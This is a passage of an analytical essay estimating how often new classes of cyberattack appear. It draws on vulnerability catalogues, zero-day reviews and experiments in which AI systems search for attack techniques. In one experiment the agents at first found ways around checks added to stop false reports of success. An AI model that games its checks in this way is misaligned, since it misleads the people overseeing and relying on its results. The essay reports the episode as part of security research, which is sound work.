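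The burst of new classes in the 1990s may partly reflect older ideas being published for the first time. Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure* describes Zardoz, an exclusive mailing list where specialists discussed new flaws from 1989, often only in hints. Bugtraq opened for public discussion in November 1993, and an idea that circulated privately in 1990 might well have reached the public record only after that. Memory corruption is one of the better-documented classes, yet Meer (2010), in *Memory Corruption Attacks, The (almost) Complete History*, says that a great deal of information about the years after the Morris worm has been lost.

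The estimate therefore depends on the period chosen. Counting from 1995 gives 13 classes in 32 years and a 70% chance of at least one in the next three years, which is probably too high because the period begins just as the burst does. Counting from 2002 gives five classes in 25 years and a 45% chance. The 55% figure for the whole period falls between them only because it averages a very quiet time with a very busy one.

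The moderate total contains only three classes from the 17 years since 2010, compared with ten from the 20 years before, although growth in the field should have pushed the rate up. Arce (2005), in *The Land of the Blind*, put the number of security vendors at close to 700 after ten years of frantic expansion, and both researchers and the systems they study have multiplied since. So the rate per researcher has fallen a great deal. Researchers may already have found the easier classes, or better design may have removed some before anyone could find them.

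It may also be too early to recognise the latest classes. TaoSecurity's *Does Anything Really "End" In Digital Security?* quotes a colleague's remark that Aleph One's 1996 article on buffer overflows "took a set of bugs and made them into a class". Anderson had described the problem 24 years earlier, so somebody counting classes in 1985 could easily have missed it. It is just as easy to count a class that isn't new. Arce considered whether the Witty worm of March 2004, which spread through a flaw in a security product, was a new type of attack. He concluded that it might only be a symptom of the industry's rapid growth, and warned that such things are hard to identify for observers who are part of them.

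If two classes from the past decade are still unrecognised, the estimate changes fairly little, with the moderate total rising to 17 and the three-year chance rising from 55% to 59%.

Secret discoveries are harder to allow for, because nobody knows how many there are. The pay-TV hackers had no reason to publish, and we know about them only because two academics were paying attention. Others have a financial reason to keep quiet. Duo reports that in 2012 a broker quoted $100,000 to $250,000 for one method of breaking into iPhones. Most such methods surely belong to known classes, but someone who discovered a new class would have the same incentive. If the public record is missing a quarter of all classes, the moderate total should be 20 and the three-year chance 65%.

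Hindsight has the largest effect, because it determines what counts as one class. When cross-site scripting became public, people disagreed about what it was. On the day of CERT's advisory, Slemko (2000), in *Cross Site Scripting security issue*, said the name was not entirely accurate. Two days later Hollebeek (2000), in *recent 'cross site scripting' CERT advisory*, listed the belief that it was "a single bug or problem" first among the press's misconceptions. Today it looks like one class because it has one name, and power analysis looks separate from timing attacks partly because Kocher gave it a different name. The generous total is more than twice the strict one, although both come from the same 19 entries. Allowing for both luck and this difference in counting, the three-year chance could be anywhere from about 20% to about 80%.

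### Dating by first use

A defender may care more about when attackers begin to use a new class than about when researchers describe it. Ten of the 15 classes in the moderate total have a documented use outside research. The other five are timing attacks, power analysis, request smuggling, Rowhammer and speculative execution, and four of these exploit how hardware behaves. They are often harder to carry out than the alternatives, and an attacker who can send a phishing email seldom needs them. They also tend to leave little evidence, so some use may have gone unnoticed.

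Ten classes in 57 years gives a rate of 0.18 a year, with a 95% range of 0.08 to 0.32. The chance of at least one first use in three years is 41%, compared with 55% for first publication. Counting by first use instead of first publication also lowers the chance from 38% to 31% using the strict total, and from 63% to 50% using the generous total.

The timing also changes, with only one of the ten first uses dating from the 1990s, four from the 2000s and three from the 2010s. The classes discovered in the burst around 1998 reached victims much more steadily, over the next 15 years or so.

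For these ten classes, the median lag between first description and first known use is about six years. This is probably an overestimate, because several of the first uses may have happened earlier than the dates given. The lags also vary too much for the median to be reliable. The lag was 35 years for supply-chain compromise and a few days for prompt injection, while pay-TV hackers used fault attacks before anyone had publicly described them. Use before description may be more common than one case in ten, because attackers who discover a technique first rarely leave a dated record.

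## What catalogues and yearly reviews record

The count of 15 new classes in 57 years depends heavily on hindsight. Records that people keep as they go have much larger totals, but very few of their entries were new classes of attack. As of October 2026, MITRE listed 956 types of flaw, researchers had nominated 63 pieces of work in the latest yearly vote on web hacking techniques, and Google had counted 90 zero-days in 2025.

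### Three catalogues

MITRE maintains three public catalogues. CWE lists types of flaw, CAPEC (Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification) lists common ways of exploiting flaws, and ATT&CK lists actions attackers have taken in real intrusions.

A CWE entry explains how a type of flaw arises, what an attacker could gain from it, and how to detect and prevent it. Each entry belongs to a four-level hierarchy, which MITRE's *2025 key insights* (2025) lists from most abstract to most specific as pillar, class, base and variant. A new entry at the lower levels usually subdivides an existing one.

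MITRE's *Differences between Version 1.9 and Version 1.10* gives 658 weaknesses for the older of those versions. By September 2019 MITRE (2019) counted 808, and MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) gives 956 for version 5.0, released on 28 October 2026. (The larger total of 1,477 entries in version 5.0 includes headings and alternative views of the same list.)

The list therefore grew by 148 weaknesses in seven years, or about 21 a year. But 108 of those were added by version 4.3, while MITRE was extending CWE from software to hardware, and only 40 have been added since. MITRE classed 20 of the 26 weaknesses new in version 4.3 as hardware. Chips had flaws long before that, so most of the growth came from MITRE's decision to widen the list's scope.

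Over the same seven years, the moderate count of attack classes rose by one, with the addition of prompt injection. MITRE added an entry for it in version 4.16, less than three years after Willison named it. Other recent additions look more like finer divisions or filled gaps. In September 2025 MITRE (2025) added an entry for insecure settings in generative AI models, which is a configuration mistake in a new kind of product. Version 5.0 added one for chips that behave differently from the simulation their designers tested. MITRE says this entry fills a "coverage gap", and engineers had known about such mismatches for years. Version 5.0 also added fields for recording how similar weaknesses differ, which will make further division easier.

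CAPEC has grown more slowly. It had 512 attack patterns in August 2017, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2017), and has 559 in the latest version, MITRE's *CAPEC List Version 3.9*. The three patterns added in August 2017 are all ways of registering a deceptive name, using a likely misspelling, a word that sounds the same, or a letter that looks the same. In September 2019 MITRE (2019) added two more, breaking out of a virtual machine and looking for files on a computer, neither of which was a new idea.

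ATT&CK groups its techniques under "tactics", the goals an attacker has at each stage. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for business systems in the October version. About two thirds of these entries are therefore sub-techniques, which are by definition finer divisions of techniques. In April MITRE had split one tactic, "Defense Evasion", into two, and in October it restored a technique for mobile phones that it had retired several versions earlier. Both changes made the catalogue longer without any attacker doing something new. The October version also added techniques that involve AI. Some of these may turn out to be new, but using AI to do something familiar does not break a new assumption.

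The same problem affects statistics based on these catalogues. Cyentia's *The Evolving CVE Landscape*, sponsored by the security company F5, found that the number of different CWE weaknesses among the flaws disclosed each month rose from 20 to more than 130 in a decade. This is probably because people reported many more flaws and labelled them more precisely, not because attacks became six times as varied. MITRE encourages more precise labelling by recommending base and variant labels wherever possible.

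### Six years to describe Spectre

The entries for speculative execution show how long a catalogue can take to absorb a new class of attack. MITRE's first response was quick. Spectre and Meltdown became public in January 2018, and MITRE's own team submitted an entry for processors that optimise away a security check on 7 March, according to CVELogic's *CWE-1037*.

This was too narrow. Scott Constable, a researcher at Intel Labs, explains that the first version of Spectre also affects program decisions unrelated to security. Chip makers sometimes used three other entries, but none fitted either. One covered only checks made by the hardware itself. Another applied only when the attacker and victim shared hardware, although Spectre can work over a network. The third, which GCVE's *CWE 1342* (2021) dates to October 2021, implied that processors should clear the traces of discarded work, which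 is often impractical.

At the end of 2021 Intel proposed one new entry to fill the gaps. In September 2022 MITRE asked for several, which would replace some of the old ones. Intel worked with AMD, Arm and other companies on what became a general entry, CWE-1420, and three more specific ones for the main root causes. CVE Find's *CWE-1420 Detail* (2024) dates the general entry to 29 February 2024, just over six years after the disclosure. In Dark Reading's *MITRE Rolls Out 4 Brand-New CWEs for Microprocessor Security Bugs*, a MITRE representative describes the work as some of the most technically challenging the programme had done.

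Because of the delay, Intel had to borrow the wording of a general entry on side channels when it disclosed a related flaw in 2021. Constable says such vague descriptions can make it hard for customers to work out what is wrong or how serious it is.

MITRE's *CWE-1420* places the general entry at the base level, under a more abstract heading called "Incorrect Resource Transfer Between Spheres". Depending on the level, a count of CWE entries could give no new class, because the heading was already broad enough, or eight new weaknesses, if it includes the four that did not quite fit. The working definition gives one class, dated to 2018.

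A six-year delay also makes CWE a poor place to look for recent classes. A class that appeared in 2023 would not have a full entry until 2029 if it took as long to describe.

### The yearly list of web hacking techniques

A yearly vote should record new techniques much sooner than a catalogue does. Jeremiah Grossman, a web security specialist, began publishing a list of the best new web hacking techniques in 2006. According to PortSwigger's *Top 10 Web Hacking Techniques*, the project stopped in 2015, and PortSwigger, which makes tools for testing websites, revived it in 2017. Researchers nominate published work, the community votes for fifteen finalists, and a panel chooses the top ten.

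For *Top 10 web hacking techniques of 2025*, Kettle (2026) again invited refinements as well as novel techniques, so an entry need not be a new class of attack.

The number of nominations is a poor measure of how many techniques people invented. *Top 10 web hacking techniques of 2022* reported 46 nominations, then a record. For 2024, Kettle received 121 and kept 103 after removing those that were from the wrong year, off topic or not innovative. For 2025 there were 63. Invention is unlikely to have fallen by half in a year, and Kettle suggests that AI may have distracted people.

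The top ten for 2025 is a better sample because a panel examined every entry. The last column applies the working definition.

| Place | Technique | What it builds on | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Using error messages to detect and exploit template injection | Old methods for SQL injection | Refinement |
| 2 | ORM leaks as a general method | Leaks in particular frameworks | Candidate |
| 3 | Using redirect loops to reveal a server's hidden requests | Server-side request forgery | Refinement |
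| 4 | Exploiting the conversion of unusual characters | Attacks known for years | Refinement |
| 5 | SOAPwn | A flaw in Microsoft's .NET that affects many products | Refinement |
| 6 | Learning the size of another site's response | Cross-site leaks | Refinement |
| 7 | Poisoning an internal cache in Next.js | Web cache poisoning | Refinement |
| 8 | Learning where another site redirects a visitor | Cross-site leaks | Refinement |
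| 9 | Misusing a feature of HTTP/2 | Old flaws in a newer protocol | Refinement |
| 10 | Exploiting programs that read the same input differently | Known disagreements of this kind, including request smuggling | Refinement |

Two of the ten are cross-site leaks, which let a hostile page infer something about another site from side effects in the visitor's browser. These leaks are side channels, and Kettle thinks side channels became a core part of web attacks in 2025.

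The only plausible candidate for a new class is the ORM leak. An *object-relational mapper*, or ORM, is a layer of code that turns a program's requests into database queries. Many websites let visitors search or filter records through one. In an ORM leak, the attacker looks at which records match a filter and deduces a value that the site never displays. Prepared statements, the main defence against SQL injection, do not prevent this, because they stop input from becoming a command and an ORM leak does not need it to.

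It still seems better to call it a technique. The remedy is ordinary access control that restricts which fields a visitor can search. In the 1970s, database researchers were also already studying how to deduce hidden values from permitted queries. Kettle praises the work for turning a niche flaw into a general method. Shacham did something similar for code reuse, which the working definition also counts as a technique.

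Some researchers present their own work as a new class of attack. One nomination for 2025 had "New Web Exploit Class" in its title. According to the summary on the nominations page, the attack reached protected video streams by chaining services that did not require a login. Missing access checks like these are among the oldest flaws on the web, and the nomination did not make the top ten.

A known class can produce new techniques for many years. Request smuggling dates from 2005 but was still one of the two main themes of the 2022 list. A member of that year's panel wrote that there seemed to be "an infinite amount of anomalies among proxies", the servers that pass requests along. Kettle expected new techniques to keep appearing until nobody uses the older version of the web's protocol.

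In the same post, Kettle observed that "outright novel techniques and class-breaks have gotten rarer", although more people than ever were refining known attacks and sharing their findings. This is one expert's impression, but Kettle had read the nominations for several years running. It is also consistent with the count of classes, which includes only three since 2010.

### Exploits caught in use

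Catalogues of flaws and votes among researchers don't show what attackers use. Grossman wrote in his introduction to the top ten for 2008 that it was unclear which of the techniques, "if any", would become common in attacks, though attackers had already used some. Reviews of zero-days are better evidence of what attackers use, because they cover only flaws that attackers exploited. Google's Project Zero has tracked such flaws since mid-2014.

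| Year | Zero-days reviewed | Main finding about novelty |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 | 6 (25%) closely related to flaws already disclosed |
| 2021 | 58 | 2 stood out as novel; 39 were memory corruption |
| 2022 | 41 | 17 (41%) variants of flaws already reported |
| 2025 | 90 | About 35% were memory corruption |

The 2020 figures come from Maddie Stone's *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*. Some of the six exploits differed from an earlier one by only a line or two of code. Stone (2022) found that at least nine of 18 zero-days from the first half of 2022 were variants of previously patched flaws. The figure for the whole year comes from *The ups and downs of 0-days* (Stone, 2023).

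Stone uses "variant" more narrowly than the working definition does, to mean a flaw nearly the same as a particular earlier one. Most of the remaining flaws (75% of the total in 2020 and 59% in 2022) could therefore still belong to old classes.

*A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021* is the most useful review because it directly addresses whether anything was new. Stone concluded that attackers were succeeding with the same methods, targets and kinds of flaw as before, and called all but two of the 58 flaws "pretty 'meh' or standard". Of the 39 that were memory-corruption flaws, 17 involved a program using memory it had already released, and most of the others were of equally well-known kinds.

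The two exceptions were both part of FORCEDENTRY, an attack on iPhones that arrived in a message and worked without the victim touching anything. The first flaw was what Stone calls a "classic integer overflow", an arithmetic error, in code for reading images, but the attackers exploited it in a very unusual way. An old image format includes simple logical operations, and they combined more than 70,000 of these into a small computer inside the image decoder. The second exploit escaped from the *sandbox*, a barrier around untrusted code, using only errors in the program's logic. Nearly every other sandbox escape that defenders had caught relied on memory corruption.

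Neither exploit used a new kind of flaw. The first was arguably a new technique, but it broke the same assumption as return-oriented programming, that attackers who cannot add code cannot run arbitrary computations. The second used logic errors, which are as old as programming. On a strict reading, none of the 58 was a new class of attack.

Only five of the 58 exploits were publicly available, so Stone could usually analyse the flaw but not the method of exploiting it. A new technique could have gone unnoticed in many of the other 53.

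Google's review of 2025 covers more cases but contains less information about novelty. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 zero-days in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Besides memory corruption, they found many cases of command injection, SQL injection, unsafe deserialisation and missing access checks, and they described the year's flaws as "known, yet prolific, problems".

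They single out one flaw whose class "may be new publicly". The flaw was in the part of Android that runs apps, and it let an attacker who had taken over the browser reach a much more powerful part of the phone. But it was memory corruption during deserialisation, so it combined a class from the 1970s with one from 2009. Google had also seen attackers take the same route before, using flaws that already had fixes.

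Reported flaws follow much the same pattern as exploited ones. The top three entries in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) are cross-site scripting, SQL injection and cross-site request forgery, all of which were public by 2001. However, MITRE found no known exploitation of the year's cross-site request forgery vulnerabilities, so a high rank does not mean that attackers often use a weakness.

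### The chance that the next case is new

Finding no new classes among 58 zero-days puts the upper limit on their true share at roughly 5%, with 95% confidence. If 5% of all zero-days belonged to new classes, the chance of seeing none in 58 would be 0.95^58, or about 5%, and a larger share would make that result even less likely. Dividing three by the number of cases gives almost the same limit. Counting both parts of FORCEDENTRY as new would raise the observed share to 3% and the upper limit to about 10%.

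This calculation treats the 58 cases as independent, but some were linked. Attackers used five of the zero-days against Microsoft's Exchange email server in only two campaigns, and the two parts of FORCEDENTRY belonged to one attack. If the 58 counted as only 40 independent cases, the upper limit would be about 7%.

Even an upper limit of 5% is weak evidence about rare events. With 90 zero-days a year, it would allow four or five new classes every year, far more than anyone has recorded. The count of first uses gives 0.18 new classes a year, which would be about 0.2% of zero-days if every new class appeared as one. To set an upper limit that low, Google would have to review about 1,500 zero-days without finding a new class, which would take more than 16 years at the 2025 rate. The 2021 review is therefore consistent with a low rate of new classes but too small to establish one.

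The *Good–Turing estimate* uses more of the information in a set of cases. It divides the number of classes seen exactly once by the total number of cases to estimate the chance that the next case belongs to a class not yet seen. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it during wartime codebreaking, and Good published it in 1953.

Suppose a company has recorded 20 attacks, of which nine used memory corruption, six SQL injection, three unsafe deserialisation, one request smuggling and one a padding oracle. Two classes appear only once, so the estimated chance that the next attack belongs to a class the company hasn't recorded is 2 divided by 20, or 10%.

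If we removed one of the 20 records at random, its class would be missing from the other 19 only if that record was the sole example of its class, which is true of two of the 20. The estimate assumes that the next attack is about as likely to belong to a new class as the removed record is to belong to one missing from the rest.

"Unseen" here means new to the company, but not necessarily to the world. The estimate also depends on how finely the company classifies its attacks. If it split the nine cases of memory corruption into four narrower types, two of them with a single case each, then four types in total would appear exactly once, and the estimate would double to 20% even though the attacks were the same. The strict and generous counts of attack classes differ so much for the same reason.

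Good–Turing has two more serious problems when the cases are attacks. It was designed for things like words in a text or species in a forest, where each new observation comes from the same mixture as the old ones. Attackers, however, change their methods when defenders change theirs. If the company blocked memory corruption and SQL injection completely, 15 of its 20 past attacks would no longer be possible, and the attackers would look for something else. The next attack would then be more likely to be new than estimated. A method that works also attracts imitators, who fill the record with repeated cases and push the estimate down.

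Defenders also miss attacks, and they probably miss new kinds more often. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 attacks belong to new classes, and defenders detect half of the familiar attacks but only a tenth of the new ones. They would record 450 familiar attacks and 10 new ones, so new classes would seem to make up about 2% of attacks when the true share is 10%. Collecting more data in the same way would not correct this.

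Stone raised the same possibility in the 2021 review, asking whether defenders kept finding the same patterns "because that's what we know how to detect". The record has suspicious gaps. Attackers are very interested in messaging apps, but Project Zero knew of only two zero-days in them since 2014. It knew of none in cloud services, processors or the chips that connect phones to mobile networks.

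Project Zero counted 25 zero-days in 2020 and 58 in 2021, and Stone attributes most of this rise to better detection and disclosure rather than to more attacks. Twelve of the 58 probably became public only because Apple and Google's Android team had recently begun to disclose which flaws attackers were exploiting. By the 2022 review, the total for 2021 had risen to 69.

The gaps remained in 2025. Charrier and colleagues think their count of 14 zero-days in devices at the edge of company networks, such as routers and firewalls, is too low, because most of these devices cannot run the software that detects intrusions. They also suspect that recorded attacks on browsers fell partly because attackers had become better at hiding.

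Stone thinks that attackers probably do succeed with known kinds of flaw most of the time, since researchers looking for flaws do too, but that a few surprises should have turned up among the 58. This seems right, because detection bias could easily hide several new classes but is unlikely to hide a majority of attacks.

### Why attackers reuse old techniques

Researchers publish dozens of techniques a year partly because novelty gets them onto Kettle's list or earns a large bounty from Microsoft. Attackers want access to a system, and a new technique takes time and expertise that they could spend on something more reliable. They also risk losing the technique, because a defender who catches an exploit can study it.

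Incomplete fixes make it even easier for attackers to reuse old techniques. Between 2018 and 2020, a single group attacked Internet Explorer through four very similar flaws, exploiting each in the same way. Microsoft's patch after the second attack did not stop it, and the company needed another two months later. Stone estimates that a quarter of the zero-days detected in 2020 might have been avoided with more thorough investigation and patching.

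In the 2022 review, Stone notes that delays in getting fixes to Android phones let attackers use publicly known flaws as if they were zero-days. One flaw in the Linux kernel remained open on some Android phones for 14 months after Linux had a fix.

Old techniques also still work where makers have not installed defences against them. Charrier and colleagues describe an exploit against Samsung phones, hidden in image files uploaded to a malware database in 2024 and 2025. It used jump-oriented programming, a variant of code reuse that researchers had developed well over a decade earlier. Samsung's image library had no control-flow integrity, so the attackers did not need a newer technique.

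Old flaws also return in new products. Kettle writes of the ninth entry on the 2025 list that whenever a new protocol appears, "you'll find old flaws resurfacing in fresh code". Developers who were not involved the first time repeat the mistakes, and researchers can publish the attack as a new technique because nobody has tried it on that protocol before.

Attackers do innovate when they have to. FORCEDENTRY was an attack on one of the best-protected consumer products, and Stone presents it as an example of what attackers would need to do everywhere if defences were good enough. Charrier and colleagues report that in 2025 companies that sell spyware to governments found new ways past barriers recently added to phones. Other attackers chose easier targets instead. Almost half of that year's zero-days were in products for businesses, the highest share Google had recorded.

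Memory corruption's share fell from 67% in the review for 2021 to about 35% in the review for 2025. The two reviews come from different teams at Google and cover a different mix of products, so the real change may be smaller. Attackers who moved away from memory corruption seem to have turned mainly to command injection, deserialisation and missing access checks, which are also known classes. While so many known classes still work, a long record of reuse is weak evidence of what attackers could invent if defenders blocked all of them.

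## Whether AI systems find new classes of attack

People found every class in the historical count, and few people had the time and skill to look. AI systems now do some of this work. If they can also find new classes, these may appear more often in the years ahead than the historical rate of about one every four years, by the moderate total.

### Automated search before language models

*Osiris* (Weber, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2021) described a program that searches processors for side channels. It split a timing side channel into three steps: put part of the processor into a known state, let something change that state, then time an operation to see whether the state changed. The program filled these steps with instructions from a standard list, without knowing in advance which would work together, and tested the combinations. In more than 500 hours on five Intel and AMD processors, it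 found some known side channels and four new ones.

Earlier tools had been narrower, and one of them could find only variants because it recombined pieces of known attacks. The four channels Osiris found are also variants under the working definition, because they break the assumption that timing reveals little, which had already failed in 1995. But they could evade some existing detectors and undermine several proposed designs for safer caches. Weber and colleagues concluded that each defence against side channels is based on a model of attackers' known capabilities.

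Osiris could find only attacks that fitted its three steps and showed up as a difference in timing. It could cover five of the 12 known timing channels that the group considered. A language model isn't limited to a fixed pattern, since it can read a specification and suggest an attack in words. At first this didn't seem to help much. Tom's Hardware's *Report claims 'the era of AI hacking has arrived'* quotes Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, who told NBC in 2025 that she hadn't "seen anybody find something novel" with AI. She also said that this would advance, which it did within about a year.

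### The HTTP Terminator

James Kettle, who runs the yearly list of web hacking techniques, has done the most direct test so far. His *Can AI do novel security research?* (2026) describes the HTTP Terminator, an AI system that invents attack techniques and tries them on live websites. He tested it on request smuggling, which he had studied for four years, so that he would notice if it presented an old idea as new.

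Before building the system, Kettle tested whether language models could come up with a technique that he had invented but never published. At first, the best models then available never did. Their success rate rose to 5% after he narrowed the question and ruled out a less useful answer, which was easier for him because he knew what he was looking for. He then gave them a related technique as a hint, but they copied the wrong part of it and the rate fell to zero. When he repeated the test with newer models shortly before publication, the hint raised the rate to 30%.

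When Kettle asked a model outright for new smuggling techniques, it mostly produced old ones, many apparently taken from his own papers. He got better results by giving the model only one to three sentences of a technical specification at a time, so it had less to imitate. His system split 138 specifications into about 15,000 fragments and produced 30,000 different candidate attacks. It tested these on websites whose owners had authorised it, and confirmed roughly 700 vulnerable systems.

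The figure of 700 is a count of systems, not techniques. One candidate worked on more than 200 websites running several server products. It came from a line in a specification that Kettle says he would never have paid much attention to.

The system checked whether one request changed the response to a separate, ordinary request, without specifying what the change should look like. It could therefore detect kinds of failure that Kettle hadn't thought of, as long as they made one request interfere with another.

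### What the system found alone

Without Kettle directing each step, the system invented new ways to trigger request smuggling, confirmed that they worked, and showed that some could do real damage. An agent also proposed 16 ideas for making a difficult later stage of the attack more reliable, and the system tested all of them. One worked, and it was very effective on a large group of targets. These techniques are new, but they all belong to a class of attack that dates from 2005.

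The models were much worse at judging their own success. They made mistakes typical of a badly trained beginner, and when Kettle added checks, the agents at first found ways around them. He ended the false reports of success by having ordinary code that the agents couldn't change decide whether they had succeeded.

Kettle was also more involved in the stage he calls the *cascade*, where one discovery suggests the next. Two collaborators once used an idea from the project to break into a login server that the system should already have found. When Kettle looked into why the system had missed it, he found a bug in his testing code that had been spoiling a whole group of attacks the system had invented months earlier.

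The claimed new class also came from the cascade. Kettle had the system explain each of its findings and consider what else the explanation might imply. The system automatically tested new ideas for request smuggling, but these led only to small discoveries. It passed ideas for other kinds of attack to Kettle, who thought three were worth pursuing.

One of the three started from the observation that web servers may use the same code to read requests from visitors and responses from other servers. A rule written for responses may then be wrongly applied to requests. On some but not all runs, the system produced the more general idea that a request could exploit any feature meant for responses. Kettle recognised how widely this might apply, searched for earlier work and validated the idea. He named it *Shared-Parser Confusion*, and writes that "neither of us would have discovered it alone".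 That seems fair, because the system produced the idea but would not have picked it out from the many others it produced.

### Is Shared-Parser Confusion a new class?

PortSwigger, Kettle's employer, calls it "a genuinely new class of vulnerability" in its summary, *Can AI Do Novel Research?* (2026). The full paper's conclusion uses the more modest phrase "novel attack concept".

It does well on the assumption test. Designers of several unrelated products seem to have assumed that nobody sending a request could use a feature defined only for responses. Some may never have considered the question, but the same is true of most of the assumptions in the historical count.

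The defence test is harder to pass. Kettle's remedy for request smuggling is for servers to stop using the older version of the web's protocol with each other, and this also stops the smuggling attacks he built on Shared-Parser Confusion. Many sites haven't made the change, but a known remedy was enough to rule out format strings, so by the same standard Shared-Parser Confusion should fail too. Kettle expects it to have consequences well beyond request smuggling, and the verdict should change if somebody demonstrates one that the remedy doesn't stop.

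On the catalogue test, the demonstrated attacks fit an existing entry in MITRE's list of weaknesses, for servers that interpret the same request inconsistently. They also have a precursor in Orange Tsai's research on the Apache web server. Kettle calls it the closest published work, but says that the overlap is partial and that Tsai didn't extend the idea to other servers. Shacham's work had a similar relationship to earlier research on code reuse.

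For now, Shared-Parser Confusion is best counted as a technique, though it has a good chance of later being counted as a class. Counting it as a class now would raise the moderate total from 15 to 16 and the three-year chance of a new class from 55% to 57%.

Kettle designed the experiment, ran it and judged whether its results were new. PortSwigger sells tools for testing websites, and in *Can AI invent new attack techniques?*, Hughes (2026) uses the research to introduce Burp AT, the company's AI testing product. The finding that experts still matter also suits PortSwigger, because its customers are experts.

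Outside opinion is favourable but limited. Risky Business' *James Kettle on inventing new attack techniques with LLMs* (2026) accepts the work as genuinely novel but warns that a single request to a model won't produce such results. In May, the same outlet had run an interview sponsored by PortSwigger, *Sponsored* (2026), about turning the research into a product. PentesterLab's *AI as a research partner, not a replacement* (2026) calls the web research good but considers the method the bigger lesson. Kettle has released the system's code and reports many of its failures, so other researchers can check much of the work.

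### Many more flaws of known kinds

Most of what AI systems find belongs to known classes of attack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April so they could secure their software. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on tests that mostly measure how well a model can exploit flaws.

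The model's advantage in finding flaws was less clear. In May, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations was 262% above their 2025 baseline, but they had also begun spending far more on looking for them. In curl, a heavily audited program, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite security researchers but said it hadn't revealed any entirely new classes of vulnerability. This is useful but not very strong evidence, because new classes are so rare that a thorough search of one company's code would probably find none. An organisation securing its software also has little reason to ask for a new kind of attack when so many old ones remain.

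In 2026, AI systems from Google and Anthropic independently found an old flaw in EDK II, the code that most hardware makers use for the software that starts a computer. The flaw was a buffer overflow, a class that Anderson described in 1972. According to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026), the mistake dated from April 2008. Google's team found it in May with a system built on its Gemini models, an unreleased Anthropic model found it in early September, and it became public in October. People had missed it even though researchers reported nine other flaws in the same package in January 2024.

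The flaw went unnoticed for 18 years and was then found twice in about four months. Something similar happened with Meltdown, and better tools are again the obvious explanation.

AI systems can also combine old steps. Enterprise Security Tech quotes Mayank Kumar, an engineer at the security company DeepTempo, on one such attack, HTTP/2 Bomb. An AI agent guided by a researcher joined two long-known methods that nobody had bothered to combine. By the working definition, the result is a technique rather than a new class, but it still got past defences that Kumar says were fixed limits, each designed with one method in mind.

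Criminals have also started to use AI this way. Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) reports what Google thinks may be the first known case of criminals using AI to find and exploit a zero-day. TrustedSec's *AI Offense is Not Noclip Mode* argues that the near-term danger comes from AI making it easy to keep trying well-understood methods, rather than from new kinds of attack. The evidence from 2026 mostly supports this view.

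### The undisclosed weaknesses in cryptography

The most surprising AI discoveries of the year may be in cryptography, but little about them is public. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that each company's researchers, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. These flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they are as old as the methods. They don't affect the US government's new post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

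The companies are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years sooner than they intended. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the "discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). "New" could mean a new kind of mathematical attack or a much better version of an old one.

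In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had helped find improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither result affected systems in use. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* describes the AES result as speeding up an existing line of attack. Both results were substantial advances, but that description makes the AES result a refinement rather than a new class of attack. Only a small group of people can judge which of the two the weaknesses announced in December are.

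*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even security experts struggled to judge how serious the problem was after a week of mixed messages. The public record may not settle the question of novelty for years. The historical count leaves out mathematical breaks of ciphers, so the weaknesses wouldn't change its total whatever they turn out to be. They are still evidence that AI systems can overturn an assumption that much of security depends on. If AI companies keep more of their discoveries secret, as they had good reason to do here, any rate based on publications will become less reliable.

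### What one experiment can show about the future rate

Kettle's experiment shows that an AI system can propose a general idea about attacks that a leading specialist hadn't had, but it provides very little evidence about how often this will happen. If the project amounted to one year of machine search and produced one new class, the 95% range for the underlying rate would be 0.03 to 5.6 classes a year, or from about a tenth of the historical rate to more than 20 times that rate. If Shared-Parser Confusion doesn't count as a new class, the range is zero to 3.7. Both ranges include the historical rate, so the experiment can't show whether machines have changed it.

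Request smuggling was also unusually well suited to machine search, because a computer can check thousands of ideas a day and tell fairly reliably which ones worked. Osiris had the same advantage, since a difference in timing is easy to measure. Karger and Schell's compiler trap door would have been a poor subject for such a search, because a system with the trap door appears to work normally. Kettle advises researchers who don't want to compete with AI to choose topics where automatic testing is extremely difficult. Machine search will probably speed up discovery much more in areas where a computer can easily check the results.

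New classes of attack became rarer after 2000 even as the field grew, so more searching has not always produced more of them. One possible reason is that each new technology brings only a few classes with it. If so, AI would find them sooner without adding to the eventual total, and discoveries in existing systems would surge, then fall back to roughly the old rate. Another possible reason is that many classes remain but are too hard for people to spot, in which case the rate could stay high for much longer.

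In 2026, Kettle still had to do part of the work of recognising an important idea among thousands, but the jump from zero to 30% in his rediscovery test suggests that such limits on AI systems can change quickly. Either a burst or a lasting increase would make a new class more likely over the next three years, so the historical estimate of 55% is more likely too low than too high.

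## When a list of attacks can be complete

Nobody needs to forecast a class of attack that a system's design makes impossible. Computer scientists have ruled out a few classes this way, most notably memory corruption. Each guarantee applies to a *model*, a simplified description of the system and of what an attacker can do and observe. A list of attacks can be complete for the model even when the real system is vulnerable to attacks that aren't on the list.

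### Rules that close a class

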